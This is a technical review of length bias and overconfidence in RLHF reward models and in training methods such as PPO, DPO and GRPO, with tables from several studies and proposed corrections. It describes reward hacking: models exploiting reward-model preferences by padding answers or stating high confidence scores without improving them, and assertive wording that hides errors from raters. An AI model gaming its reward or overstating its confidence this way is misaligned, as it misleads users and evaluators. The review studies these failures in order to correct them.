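In the last row, the team added pairs that ranked a rejected answer to the right question above a good answer to a different question. This trained the reward model to favour answers that fit the question. It was the only change to the reward model that weakened the link between reward and length on every dataset without reducing accuracy. But its effect on the trained models' answers was uneven, and on RLCD the answers were longer than with ordinary PPO.

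A KL penalty prevents the most extreme increases in length. *Loose lips sink ships* (Shen, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) found that removing the penalty in a summarisation task made summaries more than four times as long. GPT-4 preferred the shorter summaries 58% of the time.

### Separating length from quality inside the reward

Another approach lets the reward model learn the bias but keeps it in a separate part that the developer can discard. Shen and colleagues trained two reward models together, a main one with 7 billion parameters and a smaller one with 560 million, so that their combined score fit the labellers' choices. They added random noise to the smaller model's input to obscure the meaning of the text, which left little for that model to use except crude features such as length. Because the smaller model already accounted for the effect of length, the main one needed to learn less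 of it. PPO then used only the main model's score as the reward.

In Shen and colleagues' tests with an instruction-tuned Llama model, this method made answers about 15% shorter than ordinary PPO did. People preferred the new answers 57% of the time, counting a tie as half a win, though they judged only a limited number. The scores still rose with length, and Shen and colleagues acknowledge that the method reduces the bias but may not remove it.

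*ODIN* (2024) uses one reward model with two outputs, one for length and one for the quality of the content. Training separates the two, and only the quality output guides reinforcement learning. *ODIN* compares methods by the quality of their answers at each level of verbosity, which is fairer than a single win rate because a method can raise its win rate by writing more. It reports a better trade-off between quality and length than the alternatives under two reinforcement learning algorithms. It also finds that carefully tuning ordinary training could reduce excess length, but the settings interacted too much to yield firm advice.

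*ODIN* and a simple length penalty both assume that the length bias is linear. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025) measured its shape in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*. They trained an ordinary reward model, then trained a small network to predict its scores from answer length alone. Scores rose almost in proportion to length up to about 100 tokens, then levelled off and in some cases dipped. A penalty that subtracts the same amount for every token would therefore be too large for long answers or too small for short ones. Finally, they trained the reward model further, penalising correlation between its scores and the small network's predictions, and alternated updates between the two.

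They tested the result separately on pairs where people had preferred the longer answer and pairs where people had preferred the shorter one. The percentages below are for reward models built on Google's Gemma2-9B.

| Reward model | All pairs | Longer answer preferred | Shorter answer preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 66.4% | 80.9% | 47.6% |
| Length penalty | 67.3% | 79.4% | 51.8% |
| ODIN | 67.8% | 76.8% | 56.7% |
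| Bias fitting | 67.3% | 69.1% | 66.4% |

The ordinary model did worse than chance when the shorter answer was better. Bias fitting raised accuracy by 19 points in those cases but lowered it by 12 points when the longer answer was better. Zhao and colleagues argue that this drop isn't a real loss, because a model that always picked the longer answer would score 100% on those cases without understanding anything. This is partly fair, but some of the longer answers may have been preferred for their quality, and the percentages don't show how many of these the corrected model now gets wrong.

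Zhao and colleagues used each reward model to label 8,000 pairs, then trained a language model on each set of labels with DPO. Mean length fell from 267 tokens with the ordinary reward model to 189 with bias fitting, and the length-controlled win rate against the SFT model rose from 57.4% to 59.5%.

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, base their remedy on causal inference. Ideally, a reward model would give an answer the same score if only its length changed. Testing that directly would require pairs of answers that differ only in length, which are hard to produce. So they sort answers into bands by length and penalise the reward model if the spread of scores differs between bands. Their plots show higher win rates for this method than for an ordinary reward model with a length penalty. Strengthening the method's own penalty moved shorter answers up the reward model's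 rankings.

### Correcting length in direct preference optimisation

DPO has no separate reward model to repair, so the correction has to go into its objective. *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) adds a term for length. Its effect follows from the formulas in the first section. Suppose the developer subtracts α points of reward per token. The ideal trained model then satisfies

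$$r(x,y) = \beta \ln\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)} + \alpha\,\text{length}(y) + \text{constant}$$

where the constant is the same for every answer to the prompt. When Bradley-Terry compares two answers, the constant cancels and the log-odds that the first one wins become

$$\beta\left[\ln\frac{\pi(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y_1 \mid x)} - \ln\frac{\pi(y_2 \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y_2 \mid x)}\right] + \alpha\,\big[\text{length}(y_1) - \text{length}(y_2)\big]$$

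Suppose α is 0.01 and one answer is 100 tokens longer. The second part alone then gives that answer a one-point lead, which means a 73% chance of winning. If the labeller did choose it, the formula predicted the choice fairly well, so training does little to make the answer more likely. If the labeller chose the shorter one, training changes the model more. The method's drawbacks are that the developer must choose α and that the term makes the same adjustment for 100 tokens of useful advice as for 100 tokens of repetition.

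*Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) argues that DPO's calculation is sensitive to length, regardless of any bias in the labels. An answer's log-probability is a sum over its tokens, so a long answer adds more terms than a short one. The paper changes how the calculation handles the extra length and reports that answers became 10 to 40% shorter and performance improved.

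### Newer reward models can penalise long answers

By 2026, developers had spent several years trying to remove length bias, and some had overcorrected. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) used school mathematics problems to test four recent reward models and an older one based on the DeBERTa network. Each problem had a correct solution and an incorrect one, both averaging under 200 words. The researchers also used a language model to expand the correct solutions to an average of 477 words. An unbiased reward model should choose the correct solution over the incorrect one equally often, whether the correct solution is short or long.

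| Reward model | Correct solution concise | Correct solution verbose | Verbose, after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 49.5% | 83.7% | 46.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 75.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 81.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 75.5% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 69.8% |

The older model could not tell correct solutions from incorrect ones when they were similar in length. It got the verbose comparisons right only because the longer solution happened to be correct. The four newer models did worse when the correct solution was long. The AllenAI model chose an incorrect solution over a verbose correct one 44% of the time, which Fein and colleagues attribute to training data curated to remove a preference for length.

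A reward model can reasonably score a concise correct solution above a padded one, but it makes an error when it scores a wrong solution above a correct one because the correct one is long. Length may not explain the whole gap, because an 8-billion-parameter model wrote the expansions and may have made some of the solutions clumsy or introduced mistakes.

When Fein and colleagues generated 64 ordinary answers to each of several hundred open-ended prompts, the newer reward models' scores correlated only weakly with length, with averages between −0.06 and 0.13. Three of the four models tended to score longer answers slightly higher. For ordinary solutions to the mathematics problems, the correlations were all within 0.03 of zero. The penalty in the table appeared when a solution was several times its natural length, so it doesn't show that recent reward models favour short answers in general.

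The last column of the table shows the effect of a correction that requires no retraining. Before a reward model scores a text, it represents the text as a long list of numbers. Fein and colleagues averaged these lists for verbose correct solutions and for concise ones, and took the difference between the two averages as the direction that represents length. They then removed the part of each new list that lay along this direction. This worked for models that favoured length and for models that penalised it. The correction also removed the older model's only advantage and left it performing at about chance.

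The average score on a general test of reward models fell slightly, from 70.1% to 69.3%. When each reward model picked the best of 64 solutions to a mathematics problem, the correction raised the older model's accuracy from 32.8% to 36.4% but changed the newer models' accuracy by no more than 0.2 points. On open-ended prompts, the corrected AllenAI model selected answers that did worse than its earlier choices, even after adjustment for length.

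Fein and colleagues also show that a correction can lower the overall correlation between length and reward but still fail in use. They tested an earlier method, by Huang and colleagues, which estimates the effect of length from answers to many different prompts. It cut the correlation across all prompts from 0.32 to 0.04. But among answers to the same prompt, the average size of the correlation rose from 0.10 to 0.12, and for four of the five reward models it was now negative. The same-prompt correlation is the one that matters, because training and selection only compare answers to the same prompt.

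### Why zero correlation is the wrong target

People often want detail, which makes answers longer. Zhao and colleagues point out, as an objection to their own method, that raters tend to prefer a thorough explanation with evidence to a brief, vague one, and that some users ask for a long answer. If fuller answers are often better, a perfect reward model's scores would rise with length, and forcing the correlation between score and length to zero would make the model worse.

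The objection also applies to Wang and colleagues, who wanted a score that stays the same when only the length changes. That ideal is sound, because useful detail changes an answer's content as well as its length. But their method requires something stricter, the same distribution of scores at every length. If answers with useful advice tend to be longer, a reward model could meet the ideal and still be penalised. A second version of the method relaxes this condition by comparing preferred answers only with other preferred answers, and rejected answers only with other rejected ones.

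Fein and colleagues set a more defensible target, in which scores may vary with length overall, but length itself must not affect the score when correctness is the same. This is easy to check in mathematics, where a solution can get longer without its result changing. It is much harder for questions such as how to comfort a friend, where nobody can say exactly which sentences are unnecessary. The right length also depends on who is asking, which a correction for average bias cannot take into account.

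### Reasoning training has a different cause

Models that work through mathematics or code before answering can also become wordier during training. This can happen even without a rater or reward model, when a program checks the final answer and gives a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Some of the added length can then come from how the training algorithm averages over tokens.

A common algorithm for this training is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model writes several answers to the same problem, and each answer gets an "advantage", which is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Answers with a positive advantage become more likely and those with a negative one less likely. In its original form, GRPO also divides each answer's contribution by that answer's own length:

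$$\text{push on each token of answer } i \;\propto\; \frac{A_i}{\text{length}_i}$$

Suppose two of four answers are right. The rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0, so the average and the standard deviation are both 0.5, and the advantages are +1 for the right answers and −1 for the wrong ones. If one wrong answer has 200 tokens and the other has 1,000, dividing by length makes the push against each token 0.005 in the short answer and 0.001 in the long one, so training discourages each token of the long answer only a fifth as strongly. Among right answers, the same division favours short ones, because each of their tokens gets a larger push upwards. The bias towards length therefore affects wrong answers and matters most on problems the model usually gets wrong.

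A 2025 variant called Dr. GRPO addresses this by removing the formula's division by each answer's length, so that a token in a long wrong answer counts as much as one in a short wrong answer. Balancing preference data or repairing a reward model would not help, since the training uses neither.

Reasoning can also grow longer because working through more steps helps a model solve hard problems, so a reward for correct answers favours longer working. Tracking the lengths of right and wrong answers separately can help distinguish this growth from an artefact of the averaging. If only the wrong answers are getting longer, the averaging is a likely cause.

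## What answer length does to accuracy and to readers' trust

A long answer may contain reasoning, information or filler. Reasoning is the working that a model writes before it commits to an answer. Information is anything in the answer that the reader can use, and filler is everything else, such as stock openings and repetition. Suppose someone asks what 12 pens cost at three for £2:

- "Twelve pens are four sets of three, and four times £2 is £8" contains reasoning.
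- "£8, or £10 if you buy a fifth set" adds information.
- "Great question! Let's look at the price of 12 pens. The price is £8" contains filler.

Because a model writes one token at a time, reasoning can improve or spoil an answer only if it comes before the answer. If a model writes "£8, because...", the reasoning that follows can't change the £8. Extra information adds claims, which may be useful or wrong, while filler should make little difference to accuracy. An instruction such as "be brief" can cut reasoning, information and filler at once, so experiments on brevity can get opposite results depending on what the models would otherwise have written.

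*Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (DatologyAI team, 2026) compared three kinds of small models that answer questions about images: concise models, wordy models that did not reason step by step, and wordy models that did. Wordiness without reasoning did not improve accuracy on any type of question. At 2 billion parameters, the reasoning models beat the concise ones in four of eight skill groups, but at 4 billion they did so in only one. At 4 billion, the concise model was almost as accurate overall as the reasoning model (69.1% against 70.4%), although it averaged about 30 tokens per answer and the reasoning model averaged 1,284. Each also got some questions right that the other got wrong. The models differed in training data as well as length, and DatologyAI has an interest in the result because its own data selection produced the concise models.

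### Brief prompts and larger models

Hakim (2026) argues in *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* that large models sometimes reason too much. Hakim ran 31 models, with 0.5 to 405 billion parameters, on 1,485 problems from five standard tests. On 115 of the problems (7.7%), models with up to 10 billion parameters did better on average than models with at least 70 billion.

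Hakim then tested seven models on those 115 problems, using three kinds of prompt. The brief prompt limited answers to fewer than 50 words for mathematics problems, ten words for reading comprehension, and a letter with one sentence of explanation for multiple choice.

| Prompt | Four larger models | Three smaller models |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 40.2% | 84.4% |
| Brief | 66.5% | 81.3% |
| Answer only | 61.7% | 69.5% |

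The brief prompt raised the larger models' accuracy by 26.3 points and lowered the smaller models' by 3.1. It also cut the larger models' median response from 197 tokens to 78. Hakim concludes that larger models elaborate until they make errors. But showing some working seems to help, because both groups did better with the brief prompt than with the answer-only one.

The results varied between tests. The next table shows the smaller models' lead in percentage points; a negative number means the larger models were ahead.

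| Test | Problems | Standard prompt | Brief prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 28 | 71.4 | 18.8 |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning) | 29 | 56.0 | 21.6 |
| MMLU-STEM (science and mathematics) | 11 | 27.3 | −15.9 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 13 | 13.1 | −7.7 |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage) | 34 | 23.5 | 24.3 |

The two reversals in the paper's title therefore rest on 24 problems.

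BoolQ is the exception. Hakim suggests that models need room there to connect sentences from different parts of the passage, but the brief prompt asked for more text than the standard one. The standard prompt asked for only "Yes" or "No", while the brief one asked for yes or no "and why". Hakim's statistical tables also list a small improvement in the larger models on BoolQ, which doesn't fit the idea that shortening their answers caused errors.

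The way Hakim selected the problems would produce part of the overall pattern even if length had no effect. If a model gets 80% of problems right, but its errors fall on different problems whenever the prompt is reworded, then any rewording will raise its accuracy on the problems it first got wrong from 0% to about 80%. Hakim chose problems on which larger models had done badly and smaller ones well, so a new prompt was likely to bring the two groups closer. The answer-only prompt also brought them closer. Repeating the standard prompt doesn't solve this, because under Hakim's settings a model always gives the same answer to the same prompt. The experiment didn't include a reworded prompt with no length limit, which would have shown how much of the gain came from brevity.

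The scoring method may have inflated the gain. On the multiple-choice tests, the standard prompt gave only the question and the word "Answer", whereas the brief prompt asked for a letter. The scoring program searched for a letter and marked any answer without one wrong, so a model that gave the right answer in words could have lost the mark under the standard prompt. Hakim checked 200 random responses by hand and found that the program had read 98.5% of them correctly. However, such failures could be more common among problems chosen because larger models scored badly on them.

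Hakim acknowledges that the seven retested models had a larger gap than the full set, so the reduction in the gap is an upper estimate. Two of the four "larger" models, with 32 and 67 billion parameters, fall below the 70-billion threshold used to select the problems.

Hakim also didn't try the brief prompt on the other 1,370 problems. If it made no difference there, the gain of 26.3 points on 7.7% of problems would raise the larger models' overall accuracy by about two points. A loss of just over two points on the other problems would cancel that out. The experiment gives developers a reason to test shorter working on self-contained problems with one checkable answer, but it doesn't support a general instruction to be brief.

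### Uncertainty can make answers longer

Long answers may also be less accurate because models write more when they are unsure. In *Verbosity ≠ Veracity*, Zhang, Das and Zhang (2024) told 14 models to answer as concisely as possible, with a single phrase if they could. The questions covered research papers, stories, collections of documents and exam subjects, and every reference answer was at most three words long. They counted any response of more than three tokens as verbose, so a verbose response could be one short sentence. Every model gave some verbose responses on every set of questions, and GPT-4o's share ranged from 15% to 50%.

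Each response's score was its recall, the share of the reference answer's words that appeared in it. Recall favours longer responses because they have more chances to include the right words. Even so, verbose responses scored 12 points lower on average, with gaps of roughly 9 to 20 points across the five sets. Exceptions included Claude 3 Haiku, whose verbose responses scored nine points higher on one set.

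Some of the extra words were guesses. One model was asked which costumes some teenagers had to wear and answered "Pig, donkey, rabbit", when the correct answer was bunny costumes. Another described a dataset's size as "very large" instead of giving the number, 3,029.

Zhang and colleagues also measured uncertainty in four models. For the three open models they used perplexity, which is high when a model gave low probability to the tokens it wrote. For the closed model they measured how much its answers varied across repeated attempts. Uncertainty rose with length in all four. The researchers suggest that when no informative first word stands out, the model picks a safer one, often the first word of a restatement of the question. Such a word can't end the sentence, so the model has to keep writing.

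This is a correlation, and a difficult question could make an answer both longer and less accurate. In that case, shortening the answer would not supply the missing knowledge. Hakim also found that longer answers tended to be less accurate in the larger models, but uncertainty could explain this even if length itself does no harm.

Verbosity can still be a useful warning sign of uncertainty. Zhang and colleagues had a small Mistral model answer first and passed the question to GPT-4o whenever the response was verbose. Of the final responses, 16% were verbose, compared with 29% for GPT-4o alone. This also gave better answers than choosing between the models at random for the same cost. The signal makes sense when a question has a short answer and the model has been told to be brief. A long reply to "explain how vaccines work" doesn't indicate uncertainty.

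### When a correction needs room

Brevity can cause errors when the question contains a mistake. *Phare* (Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues, 2025) describes a test, built at the company Giskard, of whether models make false statements. Some of its questions treat satirical news stories in English, French and Spanish as fact. One asks which country planned to send elite units to protect French institutions if the Rassemblement National party won the elections. In the paper's example of a bad answer, the model replies that Italy would send its Carabinieri under a confidential agreement.

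Seventeen models answered these questions with either a neutral system prompt or one asking for a short answer, such as "Answer the question briefly". Each prompt had several wordings so that the result wouldn't depend on one phrase. Three LLM judges assessed each answer, and the majority decided. The concise prompts made 11 of the 17 models significantly worse at resisting the false claims, with drops of up to 20%.

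Le Jeune and colleagues suggest that a model needs space to explain why a claim is false. That is plausible for a complicated rumour, but some corrections take only a few words, such as "None, that story was satire". A request for a short answer may also prompt the model to supply the name that the user seems to expect. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations. The finding applies to rumours, health myths and other questions with a false premise. It gives no reason to expect brief answers to simple factual questions, such as what the capital of Australia is, to be wrong.

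The 17 models did not include reasoning models, which might work out that a story is satire before writing a short answer. In a December follow-up, Giskard (2025) found that the newest flagship models were not significantly more factually accurate than their predecessors from 18 months earlier. *Phare LLM benchmark V2*, a post about the same update, adds that more capable models did better on the misinformation questions. But both findings compare different models, rather than brief and neutral prompts.

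Short answers can also leave out things the user asked for. Alyosify, Imbabi and colleagues (2026), in *Say Less, Mean Better*, combined an instruction to answer in about 200 words with a mechanism that makes the model more likely to stop at the end of a sentence. Across 330 questions and three small open models, this cut tokens by 47.6%. An LLM judge found requested information missing from 22.9% of the shortened answers and 12.6% of the ordinary ones. These rates are probably too high, because the judge agreed poorly with human readers and tended to report omissions they didn't see.

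How a developer shortens an answer also matters. The judge considered 77% of the answers from this method complete, compared with 11% of ordinary answers cut to a similar length. Removing the unfinished last sentence from the cut answers raised their figure to 40%. Alyosify and colleagues had earlier tried stopping a model when it began to repeat itself, but this often lost useful information that came later. A fixed word budget can even lengthen answers. In one mathematics test, the average rose from 183 to 260 tokens because the ordinary answers were already shorter than the budget.

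### Measuring text beyond a sufficient answer

For some requests, almost any extra text is verbosity. Borisov, Gröger and colleagues (2026), in *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?*, collected 304 of them in a test called YapBench. It contains 126 requests for a single fact, 118 for one line of code or a command, and 60 unclear or minimal messages, such as "help" or "42", which call for a short question or acknowledgement.

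For each prompt, the researchers wrote the shortest answer that was still correct, clear and sufficient for a typical user. They kept trimming until another cut would have spoiled it, and they rewrote or dropped prompts on which reviewers kept disagreeing. A model's score on a prompt is its excess length in characters:

$$\text{excess} = \max(0,\ \text{length of response} - \text{length of shortest sufficient answer})$$

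The shortest answer to "Who wrote 1984?" is "George Orwell", which has 13 characters, so a response of 113 characters scores 100 because it is 100 characters longer. The overall index takes the median score in each category and averages the three medians. The index excludes reasoning that the model outputs separately from its answer.

Borisov and colleagues tested 76 models without a system prompt. The table shows the model with the least excess, the three with the most, and two others for comparison.

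| Model | Overall | Unclear messages | Facts | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 23 | 18 | 36 | 14 |
| GLM-4.7 | 66 | 139 | 59 | 2 |
| GPT-5 | 101 | 273 | 9 | 21 |
| Nova 2 Lite | 896 | 569 | 585 | 1,536 |
| GLM-4.6 | 931 | 1,064 | 411 | 1,318 |
| GLM-4.5 | 1,427 | 1,200 | 986 | 2,096 |

GPT-3.5 Turbo dates from 2023 and is far less capable than most of the models it beat, so a low score does not indicate general ability. Scores can also change greatly between versions of a model family, as with GLM, which went from 931 excess characters to 66. Newer models tended to write slightly more, but the correlation with release date was weak (0.21).

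The shortest sufficient answer is partly a matter of judgement. For the freezing point of water in Celsius, the YapBench paper uses "0°C" in one place and "0" in another. YapBench also doesn't check whether answers are correct, so a wrong one-word answer would get a perfect score. The paper's justification is that almost any assistant can handle such easy questions.

Extra text can introduce errors even when the main answer is right. In one YapBench example, Grok 4.1 Fast correctly names Mercury as the smallest planet and gives its diameter as 4,879 km. It then wrongly adds that Pluto, at 2,377 km, has a larger diameter than Mercury. YapBench measures the length of that added sentence but does not score the error.

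### Length as a guide for readers

Readers who can't check an answer may take a detailed explanation as a sign that the answer is right. Sometimes this is reasonable. YapBench includes a question about the world's largest desert, and someone expecting the Sahara might dismiss "Antarctica" as a mistake. A sentence explaining that deserts are defined by having little rain or snow would give them a reason to accept the correct answer.

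Detail can make a false answer convincing in the same way. The answer about Italy in *Phare* cited Le Monde, gave the secret plan a name and identified the two leaders who had supposedly agreed to it.

The results on uncertainty also suggest caution about judging an answer's accuracy by its length. When Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-4o about research papers, its concise responses had an average recall of 70% and its verbose ones 44%, so readers who trusted the verbose responses more would have trusted the less accurate ones. But trusting short answers would fail on the satirical questions, where brief prompts led many models to repeat more false claims.

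Liking an answer is different from trusting it. Borisov and colleagues cite research by Juneja and colleagues in which people preferred simple explanations for simple events. Preference is also not a good guide to accuracy, since Le Jeune and colleagues found that the models ranked highest by human preference did not necessarily do best on their tests.

To measure misplaced trust, researchers need to ask readers how likely an answer is to be right and compare their estimates with how often such answers are right. Suppose that 60 of 100 answers are correct, and that readers estimate a 65% chance on average when they see one-sentence explanations, but 80% when they see a paragraph about each of the same answers. The longer explanations would have raised trust by 15 percentage points without making any answer more accurate.

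They could still be useful if they helped readers tell right answers from wrong ones, for instance by exposing a faulty step. Readers' confidence would then rise for the 60 correct answers and fall for the 40 wrong ones, but the average across all 100 might not show this benefit.

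## How training shifts expressed confidence

A language model's confidence in an answer can mean three different things. Suppose someone asks a model for the capital of Australia.

- The assigned probability is a number inside the model. It might give "Canberra" a 70% chance of being the next word and "Sydney" 25%. Users don't normally see these figures.
- The stated confidence is a number that the model writes when someone asks for one, such as "95% sure".
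- The wording is how sure the prose sounds. "It's Canberra", "It's definitely Canberra" and "I think it's Canberra" differ in this way.

Expressed confidence is the confidence a reader sees in a model's stated number and wording. The number and wording can differ from each other and from the probability the model assigns to its answer. A model generates "95%" token by token, like any other text, rather than taking the figure directly from its internal probabilities.

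*The Polite Liar* (DeVilling, 2025) gives an example in which a model's confidence scores are accurate but its prose is misleading. The model reports 70% confidence on each of 50 trivia questions and gets 35 right. Every answer reads "The answer is X", so someone who sees only the prose has no reason to doubt the 15 wrong answers more than the others.

### Measuring calibration

Calibration is how closely a model's stated confidence matches the share of its answers that are correct. When a well-calibrated model states 70% confidence, it is right about 70% of the time. Researchers also use the term for the probabilities a model assigns to its answers.

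The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort answers into bins by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more answers:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\text{accuracy}(B_m) - \text{confidence}(B_m)\big|$$

Here *Bₘ* is the set of answers in bin *m*, and *N* is the total number of answers. The following table gives an invented example with 100 answers.

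| Stated confidence | Answers | Correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50 | 35 (70%) | 20 points |
| 70% | 30 | 18 (60%) | 10 points |
| 50% | 20 | 11 (55%) | 5 points |

The ECE is 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.05, or 0.14. The model is overconfident in the first two bins and slightly underconfident in the third, and ECE counts both as error.

A low ECE doesn't guarantee useful confidence figures. This model got 64 answers right, so stating 64% every time would have given it an ECE of zero, but a reader couldn't have told which answers to check. A second measure, AUROC, detects this problem. It is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A score of 1 means every correct answer has higher confidence than every wrong one, and 0.5 means the confidence figures don't help to tell them apart.

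Pretraining tends to produce well-calibrated probabilities. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains that if a model gave some group of texts too much probability, scaling that probability down would improve its predictions, so training should already have made that correction. The paper reprints OpenAI's results for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions. The pretrained model's probabilities closely matched its accuracy, but the match was worse after reinforcement learning.

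### Raters and reward models dislike doubt

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, tried to find when in training models become overconfident in their wording. They counted hedges, such as "I think it's", and emphatic phrases, such as "I'm certain it's". Among three models from the GPT-3 family, the pretrained and SFT versions used more hedges than emphatic phrases, while the RLHF version used more emphatic phrases.

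They then tested a publicly available reward model from the OpenAssistant project on questions about capital cities, paired with short replies built on 30 common phrases.

| Type of reply | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Plain ("It's...") | 4.03 |
| Emphatic ("I'm certain it's...") | 0.82 |
| Hedged ("I think it's...") | −1.86 |

Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the 5.89-point gap between plain and hedged replies would mean that raters choose the plain reply more than 99% of the time.

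Raters' real preferences were much weaker. In that reward model's training data, hedges appeared in 5.02% of rejected answers and 4.47% of preferred ones. Emphatic phrases were also slightly more common in rejected answers (2.95% against 2.72%), so the annotators disliked hedges but did not favour emphasis. In direct comparisons, they chose hedged answers 9% less often than plain ones. If that means a split of 54.5% to 45.5%, it corresponds to a reward difference of only about 0.2 points.

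This comparison is rough because the annotators judged whole answers, while the reward model scored very short replies. But the pattern resembles length bias, where a modest preference in the data also became a strong one in the reward model. Some of the hedged answers that annotators rejected may have been worse in other ways, since people often hedge when they know less.

Training that favours plain statements still makes a model sound sure. Zhou and colleagues showed 25 people the beginnings of answers to difficult questions about capital cities and asked whether they would rely on the answer or look it up. They relied on answers with plain openings nearly 90% of the time, about as often as those with emphatic ones. When the opening was hedged, they chose to look up the answer about 90% of the time.

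Sounding sure can also hide mistakes from the people who rate answers. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) told models to be cautious and uncertain in some answers, as if they didn't know the topic, and authoritative and persuasive in others. Crowdworkers, who couldn't see these instructions, marked errors in the answers. The researchers checked a sample more carefully themselves, although they acknowledge that their judgements weren't strictly unbiased.

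The crowdworkers missed factual errors, especially in assertive answers. They marked more errors in cautious answers than in answers written without any instruction about tone, although the researchers found fewer errors in the cautious ones. The cautious answers tended to be shorter, so they contained fewer claims that could be wrong.

The assertiveness of answers also correlated at 0.68 with their overall quality ratings. Assertive answers scored only slightly higher than ordinary ones, while cautious answers scored lowest. Like Zhou and colleagues' finding that annotators didn't favour emphasis, this is consistent with raters penalising doubt but giving little extra credit for certainty. The correlation doesn't prove that tone caused the ratings, because good answers may sound more assertive.

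Hosking and colleagues also found that Llama 2 13B Chat, which Meta trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than a Cohere model with the same quality ratings. They treat this as preliminary evidence that RLHF increases assertiveness. The models had different developers and training data, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of RLHF.

### Reward models favour high confidence scores

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, found a similar bias towards high stated confidence. They used RewardBench, a collection of paired preferred and rejected answers for testing reward models. They added a line such as "Confidence: 9" to each answer, along with an instruction explaining the 0 to 10 scale. High scores were between 7 and 10, and low scores between 0 and 3.

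Given two copies of the same answer with different confidence scores, the reward models consistently favoured the copy with the higher score. This held even for rejected answers, where high confidence was least likely to be justified. When the better answer in a pair had a low score and the worse one a high score, the reward models favoured the worse answer much more often than when neither had a score.

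Because of this bias, a model could raise its reward during reinforcement learning by writing "9" instead of "5" after every answer, without improving the answers. Consistent with this, SFT models gave a wide range of confidence scores on CommonsenseQA, whereas their RLHF versions mostly gave high ones. Leng and colleagues point out that preference datasets generally don't include confidence scores, so the reward models had little chance to learn to penalise high scores on bad answers.

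But RLHF did not always increase calibration error. When models answered CommonsenseQA questions without showing their working, PPO raised Mistral-7B's ECE from 0.16 to 0.18 but lowered Llama3-8B's from 0.21 to 0.17. Llama3-8B's accuracy also rose by more than four points, which would shrink the gap between confidence and accuracy even if its stated confidence stayed the same.

### What newer measurements show

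The experiments by Hosking, Zhou, Leng and their colleagues all used models from 2024 or earlier. Newer reward models may behave differently, since some recent ones penalise the very long solutions that an older one favoured.

More recent evidence mostly concerns whether models admit they don't know something, not how sure their prose sounds. According to *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025), Mei and colleagues (2025) found that reasoning models were overconfident and that deeper reasoning could make this worse, though asking a model to examine its own reasoning could help. The paper also reports that Kirichenko and colleagues (2025) found that training models to reason often made them worse at declining to answer when they should.

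The website Live in the Future reports results for models released in 2026 on AA-Omniscience, a knowledge test by the company Artificial Analysis. The test's "hallucination rate" measures how often a model gave a wrong answer instead of declining, among the questions it failed to answer correctly. The rates were 86% for GPT-5.5, 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and 36% for Claude Opus 4.7.

These figures are second-hand, and the companies have since released newer models. If the figures are accurate, confident guessing was still common in 2026 but varied widely between developers. The figures don't show whether current reward models penalise hedged wording as heavily as OpenAssistant's did.

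### Correcting the reward for stated confidence

Leng and colleagues proposed two ways to correct the bias towards high confidence scores. One, called PPO-M, retrains the reward model before PPO begins. They copied the preferred and rejected answers in each pair, adding a high confidence score to one copy of each answer and a low score to the other. They then trained the reward model to favour the high score on the preferred answer and the low score on the rejected one.

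The other method, PPO-C, keeps the original reward model but changes how PPO uses it. It removes the stated confidence before the reward model scores the answer, so a high number can't earn a higher score by itself. It then adjusts the reward:

$$r = \hat r + w(\hat r - \Delta)(s - 0.5)$$

Here *r̂* is the score for the answer without its stated confidence, Δ is a running average of recent scores, and *s* is the stated confidence, from 0 to 1. The coefficient *w* sets the strength of the adjustment, and Leng and colleagues set it to 2. If Δ is 0.4, the results are as follows.

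| Answer | Stated confidence | Calculation | Final reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good (*r̂* = 1.0) | 0.9 | 1.0 + 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 | 1.48 |
| Good (*r̂* = 1.0) | 0.1 | 1.0 + 2 × 0.6 × (−0.4) | 0.52 |
| Poor (*r̂* = −0.2) | 0.9 | −0.2 + 2 × (−0.6) × 0.4 | −0.68 |
| Poor (*r̂* = −0.2) | 0.1 | −0.2 + 2 × (−0.6) × (−0.4) | 0.28 |

High confidence therefore pays only when the answer scores above average.

PPO-M reduced Llama3-8B's calibration error on the mathematics test GSM8K by 6.44 percentage points and raised its accuracy by 2.73 points, compared with PPO using an uncorrected reward model. On CommonsenseQA without written reasoning, PPO-C had a calibration error of 0.05, compared with 0.17 for ordinary PPO, at about the same accuracy. Neither method greatly changed scores on two general tests of chat ability.

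But PPO-C did not make the model's confidence much better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. On CommonsenseQA, its AUROC was 0.58, the same as with ordinary PPO, so most of the improvement in calibration probably came from lowering confidence overall. Calibration also remained very poor on some tasks. When Llama3-8B had to answer GSM8K problems without writing out its reasoning, the PPO-C version was right only 10% of the time and had an ECE of 0.80, which implies an average stated confidence of about 90%.

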